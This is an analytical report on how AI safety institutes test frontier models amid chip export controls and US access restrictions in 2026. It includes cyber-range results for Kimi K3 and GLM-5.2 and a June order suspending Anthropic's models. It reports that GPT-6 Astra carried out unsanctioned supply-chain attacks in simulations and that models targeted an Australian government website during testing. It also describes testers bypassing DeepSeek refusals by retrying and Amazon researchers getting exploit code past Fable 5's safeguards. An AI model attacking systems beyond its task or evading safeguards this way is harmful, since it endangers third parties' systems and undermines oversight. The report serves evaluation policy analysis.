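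Because the institute keeps the files, nobody can replace or withdraw the model, and the institute can run the same test on the same weights a year later. Individual attempts will still differ, since the computer usually picks each token partly at random. Another institute can download the same files and check the results. The test questions stay private because no data returns to the developer.

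The institute can also change the model or look inside it. In October 2026, AISI reported testing open-weight protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data to make them safer. The filtering was effective, but not necessarily after fine-tuning.

Institutes sometimes test open-weight models on a cloud company's machines. Anyone may download the weights, so many cloud companies offer the models through their own APIs and charge by the token. The tester then depends on the host instead of the developer, but it can change hosts or move the model to its own machines. AISI tested the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 without using the developers' own services, but it doesn't say whether it used its own machines or a rented service.

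A host's mistakes can also change the results. The hosting company Baseten warns that bugs are common when companies rush to offer a new model on its first day, because every model has slightly different rules for formatting text and calling tools. If the host mishandles tool calls, an agent may fail a hacking task it would otherwise have completed. Baseten checks for such faults with a program called Kimi Vendor Verifier, and a tester that rents a model would benefit from running a similar check.

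### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking abilities on 23 July. They compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model for hacking, and with the leading closed American models.

CAISI (2026) gives the results of two tests. One, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, requires a model to turn known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Its 41 tasks give credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the program or gaining control over its memory. The other was AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

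| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Tasks in which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The success still shows that K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network from start to finish if given initial access. The range had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way through.

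The institutes switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards for the comparison. Cybersecurity researchers Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the assessment therefore did not compare K3 with the closed models as customers normally use them. K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

The assessment does not name the company whose machines ran K3. It says only that the institutes ran a selection of their cyber tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". At launch, K3 was available through Moonshot's own products and API, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, and the weights had not yet been publicly released. Moonshot therefore probably hosted the model for the tests, although it could have given an early copy of the weights to the institutes or to a hosting company.

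If the institutes did use Moonshot's API, they were in practice testing a closed model on a Chinese company's machines. That could explain the small selection of tests, because neither government would want to send its most sensitive questions there, but the institutes do not give this as a reason.

AISI had said it would test K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were released. Moonshot then released them, as The Decoder reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure after shaking up*. By 26 October, three months after the joint assessment, AISI had listed no follow-up among its publications.

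### How far open models trail

AISI estimated that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones by matching each open-weight model with a closed model that performs about as well, then counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes how it did this for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model made five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI also ran them on its cyber ranges.

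On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the range, The Last Ones, it only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model five months older on the short tasks, but on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it came out.

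The longer gap on the ranges may matter more, since a real attack takes many steps. AISI treats it as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. A model that is good at hacking may also get stuck on a range because it loses track of a long plan. The short-task result looks more reliable, because the same pairs matched when AISI raised the token limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks. AISI also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

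The estimate gives the age of the closed models that open-weight models have already matched, not the time they will need to match today's best. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and AISI doesn't claim that open-weight models will match them on the usual schedule. If the first open-weight model to do so appeared in January 2027, for example, the gap would be nine months. AISI also warns against applying its figures to biology or other fields outside hacking.

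### Can an open model stand in for a closed one?

A country that can't get access to closed models might test open-weight ones instead and treat the results as a guide. This works reasonably well for preparing tests. An institute can use an open-weight model to find faults in its cyber range, check its scoring, estimate how many tokens a task takes and train its staff. This work remains useful if the institute later gets access to a closed model. A weaker model may reveal an unintended shortcut in the range, though a stronger one may well find others.

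Open-weight results also show what AI can do only after a delay. If GLM-5.2 can complete a hacking task in June, the institute knows that anyone with enough hardware can use that ability, and it has reason to suspect that the best closed models could do the same several months earlier. But it can't tell how much those models have improved since, and the results come too late to serve the purpose of pre-release testing.

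Findings about safeguards carry over much less well from open-weight models to closed ones. A closed model's protections are only partly in its weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers, including the model's training, system-level controls and monitoring. A developer can also ban users who misuse its service. Only the training comes with a downloaded model. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past this by retrying a few times. They can't infer from this how long a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 would take. An institute could build its own classifiers around an open-weight model, but it would then be testing those classifiers rather than the developer's.

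Inspection methods developed on an open-weight model carry over only in part to a closed one. An institute can use the open-weight model to work out how to train a probe for deception, but even with access to the closed model's activations, it would have to train a new probe on that model. The two models were trained separately, so the same position in a layer represents different things in each.

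Behaviour is even harder to infer reliably, because it varies between models from the same company. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software that the target relies on.) If OpenAI's own earlier models were a poor guide to how often Astra would do this, a model from DeepSeek or Moonshot is unlikely to be a better one.

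## How do export controls on chips affect a country's ability to test?

An institute can test open-weight models on its own machines without the developer's permission, but buying those machines may require the American government's approval. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists Nvidia as the GPU supplier for 45% of the government-backed AI infrastructure projects it covers. CNAS finds it hard to envision any such project outside China doing without American technology in the near term.

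### Which sales need a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The main control covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance per square millimetre is high enough, which stops designers from splitting a powerful chip into several weaker ones. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has a TPP of about 5,000, so the control covers chips much less powerful than the newest ones.

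Whether the sale of a chip above the limit needs a licence depends on the destination country and on where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters. Since November 2026 it has also depended on who will use the chip remotely.

Nvidia's most advanced chips are mostly made in Taiwan, but American law still covers them. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States controls certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, which nearly every advanced chip factory uses. The law also covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country, so a Malaysian company may need an American licence to pass its servers to another Malaysian company.

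American export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. The latest control on data centres has no such exemption, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, so building the chips into a foreign server doesn't avoid it.

A buyer that is refused an export licence is left with the chips it already has, rented machines or chips from a non-American supplier. A delay can do as much damage if it comes at the wrong time. American regulations give officials 90 days to decide on an application, not counting time spent waiting for information. An institute that discovers a shortage during a week or two of pre-release testing can't buy more chips in time. Under a quantity cap, commercial cloud companies can use up a country's allowance before a testing institute orders, leaving it with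 none even if it wants only a few.

### From China to the whole world, and back

The first controls, in October 2022, restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the controls were meant to keep foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced weapons modelling and AI. The bureau was also concerned about mass surveillance. In 2023 it changed the technical limits, added more countries and extended the controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

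The Framework, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. It divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could keep buying them with few restrictions. Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could expect a refusal. Every other country got the same allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, "be it India or the Solomon Islands", according to National Law Review. Officials would presume approval up to that amount and refusal above it. A country could double its cap through an agreement with the American government, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

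The Framework also required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, under a new classification called 4E091, but it exempted open-weight models. The bureau wanted the most advanced American weights to leave the country only under strict security. The rule would not have affected testing through an API, which doesn't involve exporting the weights. However, a developer would have had to comply with the control before placing its weights in a foreign government's testing facility.

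Nvidia called the rules "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), and some allied governments also objected. In May 2025, before exporters had to comply with the main requirements, the Trump administration told its enforcement officials not to apply them, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports. The bureau formally repealed the Framework only in November 2026. The repeal also removed 4E091, but the government had already restricted two closed models through a separate order in June 2026.

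### The caps beside a testing cluster

The Framework's limits were never enforced, but they are the clearest official figures for how much computing power the American government was willing to let a middle-tier country buy. The country cap equals about 50,000 H100s, at 15,800 TPP per chip.

The Framework also had an exception for small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s (Mince, 2025, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*). Orders within this limit needed no licence and didn't count against the country's cap, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

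The table compares these limits with Isambard-AI and the 54-chip cluster from the earlier example. The testing column uses the same 1,000 long attempts, which take 13,900 chip-hours. The training column shows how long the chips, running at 40% of peak speed, would take to perform 10²⁶ operations, the Framework's threshold for closed weights.

| Amount of compute | H100s, roughly | Time for the tests | Time to train with 10²⁶ operations |
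|---|---|---|---|
| Framework's country cap, 2025–2027 | 50,000 | 17 minutes | 58 days |
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 2.6 hours | 1.5 years |
| Framework's small-order exception, per year | 1,700 | 8 hours | 4.7 years |
| Small testing cluster | 54 | 11 days | 147 years |

The testing times of less than a day again measure only capacity. Even so, the small-order exception allowed 1,700 chips, more than 30 times as many as in the small cluster. Together they would have had 136 terabytes of memory, well above the roughly 45 terabytes needed to fine-tune every weight of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. An institute could also have placed another order the following year.

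A government could therefore set a limit low enough to make frontier training impractical and still allow plenty of testing. This is the best argument that chip controls need not interfere with safety work, but it depends on how much computing power testing will need. If longer attempts and larger models increased the need a hundredfold, the small cluster would have to grow to 5,400 chips, more than three years' worth of small orders. Tests in which an agent trains its own models would increase the need further.

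There is also a good security argument against generous exceptions, because an H100 bought for testing can also be used to train models. Thirty front companies buying 1,700 chips each could together exceed the cap for an entire country. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited credible public reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. A licence requirement lets officials ask who the buyer is before the chips leave, and an honest testing institute ordering 54 chips should be able to answer easily.

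### The rules at the end of 2026

The current rules come mainly from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. They drop the worldwide licence requirement, so a British or Japanese institute can again buy advanced chips for its own use without a licence. About 40 countries still face a licence requirement that predates the rule, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the rule adds five more countries because of the risk that chips will be diverted to China.

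| Destination of the chips | Rule for H100-class chips |
|---|---|
| Britain, Japan, Germany and most other close allies | No licence for the buyer's own use |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Licence, unless the recipient's parent company is American |
| United Arab Emirates | Licence, unless everyone in the deal has prior approval |
| China and Macau | Licence, with case-by-case review under strict conditions |
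| Other embargoed countries, such as Russia and Iran | Licence, which officials presume they will refuse |

The Framework would have let the testing bodies in Singapore and Brazil each buy a small cluster without a licence. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule removes this small-order exception. Even a modest order for a public testing cluster in Singapore now needs a licence.

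An American cloud company can still ship the same chips to its own data centre in Singapore without a licence, but must report the shipments every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule therefore makes it easier for the institute to rent from an American company than to own its machines. This helps the United States keep track of the chips, but makes it harder for a country to reduce its dependence on foreign operators.

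Designing its own chips may not free a country from export controls. Contract factories now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the designer lacks the bureau's approval or authorisation. Designers from countries outside the bureau's favoured groups, such as Israel, can't qualify for authorisation and need specific approval instead.

A country's position can also change quickly. The Secretary of Commerce can add further countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule took effect three days after the bureau filed it for public inspection, and its saving clause covers shipments already on their way for only 30 days. The bureau says it will consider downgrading countries that tolerate evasion, so an ally that buys chips easily today could have its next order delayed because other companies on its territory evaded the controls.

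### Renting chips across borders

For several years, Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips while data centres there sold computing power to China. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had once advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider sent the customer no chip, software or technology.

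The November rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) to companies from China or another embargoed country. The limit applies across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing the work among several sites. The rule also covers chips already installed if the operator later starts serving such customers above the limit. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

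WilmerHale points out that the bureau had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming it needed new legal authority to restrict these rentals. The bureau now claims that some of them have been illegal since 2023, and companies may well challenge that claim in court.

The security case for the rule is strong, because refusing to sell chips to a Chinese developer achieves very little if the developer can train on 20,000 of them in Malaysia. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, made the same argument in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

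Export controls may affect an institute in a third country even if it has nothing to do with China. Suppose the institute rents 50 chips from a local cloud company that also serves a large Chinese developer. If the bureau refuses the cloud company a licence for its next shipment, the company can't expand.

Suppliers also have to check their customers' customers. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its users, the exporter has to assume the sale needs a licence. This could be awkward for a government facility that keeps some of its users secret.

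### Checking where a chip is

A location check tries to establish where a chip is, whereas paperwork shows where it was supposed to go. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a built-in key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A slow reply proves much less, because the delay could come from network congestion rather than distance.

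The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed making exporters equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location. The November 2026 rule relies instead on records and customer checks. Importing countries can also run checks. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Power use is a helpful cross-check because 1,000 H100s can draw 700 kilowatts, so a site that claims to run that many but uses far less power would need to explain the difference.

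Location checks could conflict with secure testing, because the chips in an isolated cluster can't reply to a remote server. An institute that wants to keep dangerous models and secret test questions offline would need another arrangement, such as physical inspections.

### What a supplier can withhold after delivery

A country can keep using chips it already owns even if an export licence is refused. Nvidia denied in August 2025 that its chips contain kill switches or back doors, after China's internet regulator questioned the company about the risk. Outsiders can't fully verify this, but there is no publicly known case of a supplier remotely disabling AI chips on a government's orders. The more practical risk is that the machines gradually become harder to maintain.

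Replacement chips are the weakest point because each one is a new export. Suppose an institute has 16 chips and needs 15 of them to hold a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. If 5% of the chips fail each year, it will on average lose its second chip after about two and a half years and no longer be able to load the model. If it started with four more chips, it could run the model for about seven years. For a small cluster, a few spares are cheap protection against an embargo. Controls can also interrupt servicing. After the October 2022 controls, American equipment makers withdrew engineers from some Chinese chip factories, although those factories needed far more outside help than a computing cluster does.

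Driver and firmware updates are less urgent. A driver is the software that lets an operating system use the chip, and firmware is the software that runs on the chip itself. The installed versions keep working without updates, but security flaws go unfixed, and newer AI software may eventually require a newer driver. Owners can't easily write their own firmware, because the chip accepts only versions signed by the manufacturer. The November rule covers software and technology associated with the chips as well as the hardware, but Nvidia offers its ordinary drivers for public download, and export rules generally exempt published software.

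The best-known case of export controls on software updates involves Huawei phones. After the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, temporary licences let American companies keep supporting existing Huawei phones and networks until the last licence expired in August 2020. Huawei's customers therefore had more than a year's warning, and their phones still worked afterwards.

Software licences can end much faster. In May 2025 the American government ordered the leading suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China without a licence, and some Chinese customers lost access within days. The government lifted the restriction about five weeks later. The bureau had clarified in December 2024 how its controls apply to software keys, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. A testing institute can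 reduce this risk by running its models with open-source software such as vLLM, which doesn't depend on a paid subscription.

### Testing in China

China has faced the strictest controls of any country with a large AI industry, yet its evaluators probably have enough hardware to test open-weight models. They publish little about the machines they use, but their options include American chips bought before the controls tightened, weaker chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and domestic chips such as Huawei's Ascend series.

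A Chinese institute could run these tests on old chips such as the A100, which dates from 2020. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per weight, so it would fit in the memory of 18 A100s with 80 gigabytes each, leaving little room for working memory. An A100 has about a third of the H100's peak speed, so the 1,000 attempts would take about 44,000 chip-hours, or 18 days on 100 chips.

China can now apply for better chips as well. Since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January, officials have considered sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming they should be refused. The chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200. Total shipments of a product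 to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers have received, and the sales can't delay American orders. An American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment, and the buyer has to screen its remote users.

These conditions matter a great deal to a company that wants 50,000 chips. The volume limit would hardly affect an evaluator that wants 50, but the evaluator would still need a licence, and American buyers would have priority when supplies were short.

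An evaluator could also rent chips abroad, and a testing cluster would fall far below the new 750-chip limit. However, Holland & Knight notes that the bureau interprets an older control as covering chips supplied for a data centre if a Chinese company uses more than half of the centre's computing power. An evaluator could probably rent 50 chips in a large foreign data centre with many customers, but supplying chips for a small one built mainly for Chinese users would need a licence.

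Chinese evaluators can run the open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai on any of this hardware, and Chinese developers can give them access to their closed models. The evaluators have much less access to closed American models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, and neither has announced an agreement to let a Chinese government body test a model before release. Researchers at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published risk tests of both American and Chinese models in July 2025, but the American models were already on the market.

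## What happens when a government restricts access to the model itself?

In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of its two newest models. In September it reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Britain's own supercomputers did not help in either case, because the models ran on machines Britain did not own.

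### The order of 12 June

Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April but kept it from the public, fearing it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

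On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies and agencies use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company had no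 reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models kept working.

The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said this amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an unnamed official who told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

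Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor flaws. It later reported that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test.

On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order with a second letter, which let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. It exempted no one from the licence requirement for Fable 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 came back only for a set of American organisations. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about its other partners, at home and abroad, so foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 after the legal restriction had ended.

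### Is using a model an export?

The Bureau of Industry and Security normally publishes a list of the goods, software and technology that need an export licence, and exporters check their products against it. The bureau can bypass the list by sending an "is-informed" letter, confidentially telling one company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, with no public consultation. The bureau has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

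Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter to Anthropic gave two legal grounds. One was a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation meant to keep exports from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for a worldwide ban, and the firm knows of no precedent for applying it to every foreign person.

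The bigger change was that the department counted access to a model as an export. Earlier controls on AI covered chips and, briefly and without enforcement, weights. When a customer used Fable 5, its weights never left Anthropic's control. Reddie argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that access to a capability crossed the border instead. The bureau had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and the same reasoning once left rented chips outside its rules. The House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to change this, but it was not yet law.

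The ban on access by foreigners inside the United States relied on the separate concept of a deemed export. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country. The rule applies only if the company "releases" the technology, which means revealing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that Anthropic does this when someone uses Fable 5, because the user gets an answer without seeing the weights, design or source code.

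The government could argue that a model's answers reveal the model, because a developer can collect a very large number of them and train its own model to imitate them. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing it. In response, the essay compares models to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs. It would be strange to treat distillation, a slower and less certain way of copying, more strictly.

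Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers another theory, that the controlled technology is the model's output. A detailed plan for breaking into a power company might count as technology if it is necessary for using controlled attack software. This theory fits a model like Mythos better, but it justifies controlling only dangerous outputs, not every use of the model. To defend a complete ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's classifiers can't separate dangerous outputs from the rest. The letter did not rely on this theory either, since it named the models themselves, not any particular kind of output.

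Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may have little left to decide.

A foreign testing institute is a foreign person under these rules. If remote use is an export, the department can stop any query the institute sends to an American model by sending the developer one letter, even if the institute never receives a copy of the model.

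### What testers lost in June

AISI had already done much of its work on Fable 5. Before the launch, AISI, the American government, private groups and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. CEPA notes that both governments had reviewed the model before its release.

AISI almost certainly lost access on 12 June, because the order covered all foreign persons and Anthropic shut the models down for everyone, but AISI does not appear to have said publicly whether it did. Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking for a British exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that an unnamed source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. The outcome was consistent with that claim. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest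 U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the companies and agencies exempted on 26 June were all American.

The shutdown lasted more than 18 days, longer than the week or two that testers often get before a launch. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The American testing centre examined the safeguards before and after this change. Anthropic does not mention any foreign government doing the same, so AISI had probably not tested the exact version of Fable 5 that returned on 1 July.

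AISI could also have helped settle the original dispute between Anthropic and the administration over how much the bypass allowed. It had just spent weeks attacking the same safeguards, and it was less involved in the quarrel than either side. But it would have needed the model to check, and the order took away its access.

British computers kept running throughout. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) describes work that AISI has done on Isambard-AI, which is operated by the Bristol centre where Hazell works. This work includes a study of data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data) with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. AISI could continue such research if it held the models and data itself, but it could not test Fable 5 on Isambard-AI without the weights.

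Hazell calls the shutdown "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". This argument is reasonable for ordinary users. He points to Cosine, a British company training a coding model for banks, defence firms and others that can't risk losing their tools overnight. If the model is good enough, a bank could use it in place of Fable 5, but AISI couldn't make the same substitution, because testing the British model wouldn't show whether Fable 5 can break into the bank.

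### The September dispute

AISI had at least some access to Mythos 5 over the summer, as shown by its report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents running on the model. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had been absent from the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

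ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports on a letter from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 when it came out. He also said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. According to Stan's summary of the report, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior official defended it. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Both officials were anonymous, and both companies declined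 to comment.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express.

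| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| No organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1 at its release | AISI's director, who attributes it to Anthropic |
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | AISI's director and the Cabinet Office |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI | An unnamed American official (Politico) and an unnamed British official (Bloomberg) |
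| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph; Narayan said that Britain had worked to retain access |
| AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October | Narayan |

The report of the request is quite credible because it comes from two officials in different governments. It is less certain that the request explains what happened with Mythos 5.1. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have complied, and Bloomberg had earlier reported that the company gave AISI no explanation.

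The American official also told Politico that early American review had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with this if American testers had finished with the model before AISI received it.

A rule that gives one government first access to a model can still leave another with no time to test it before release. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to submit models voluntarily for testing for 30 days before general release. If AISI can start only after the American review ends, a 20-day review leaves it ten days, and a 30-day review leaves it none if the developer launches on schedule.

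After a public launch, AISI can use a model as any customer can, but the safeguards are on and attackers also have access. AISI doesn't get even customer access to a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1.

The September request was also harder to challenge than the June order. A customer can dispute an order's legal basis in court, as Legion LegalTech did. A company can legally refuse a request, but Anthropic had reason to comply because the Department of War had labelled it a supply chain risk earlier in the year and the Commerce Department had shut down its best models in June. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, warned after the June order that the government can order companies to provide whatever they offer voluntarily.

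October's reversal is welcome for AISI but leaves most questions about its access open. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so a test of a Google model is weak evidence that either company had resumed sharing. AISI later published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that OpenAI at least is still cooperating. Narayan attributed the reversal to talks with the American side and a recent summit with King Charles that brought ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit. He did not mention a binding agreement. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

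Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute is more pessimistic, calling the exclusion from Mythos 5.1 "just the start". He said any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years is "unserious", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The October reversal is evidence against his prediction so far, but a few weeks of restored access are weak evidence of what will happen over two years.

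### How other governments fared

Britain had better access than any other foreign government, even with these interruptions. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days because of the order. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September. By then Mythos 5.1 was out, and ENISA didn't have access to it.

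Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them itself, a legal right that Britain lacks. RUSI contrasts this published procedure with the American executive order, under which a classified threshold determines which models the government sees first. European law can put pressure on an American company that sells in Europe, but it can't cancel an American licence requirement, and the company may keep its most dangerous model off the European market. RUSI also reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

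Less is known about Japan, India, Canada and Australia. If AISI was the only foreign body that had the first Mythos model for safety testing in April, none of their governments had it. By de Zoete's account, they didn't have Mythos 5.1 at its release either. They may have received something in between, but there is no public sign of it. At the G7 summit in June, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the Anthropic shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the risk of depending on a single provider.

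Australia has a particular reason to want access. AI models reportedly targeted an Australian government website and other outside systems during testing, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A country can therefore be harmed by a model's hacking before its own testers have seen the model.

### The American case and the critics' reply

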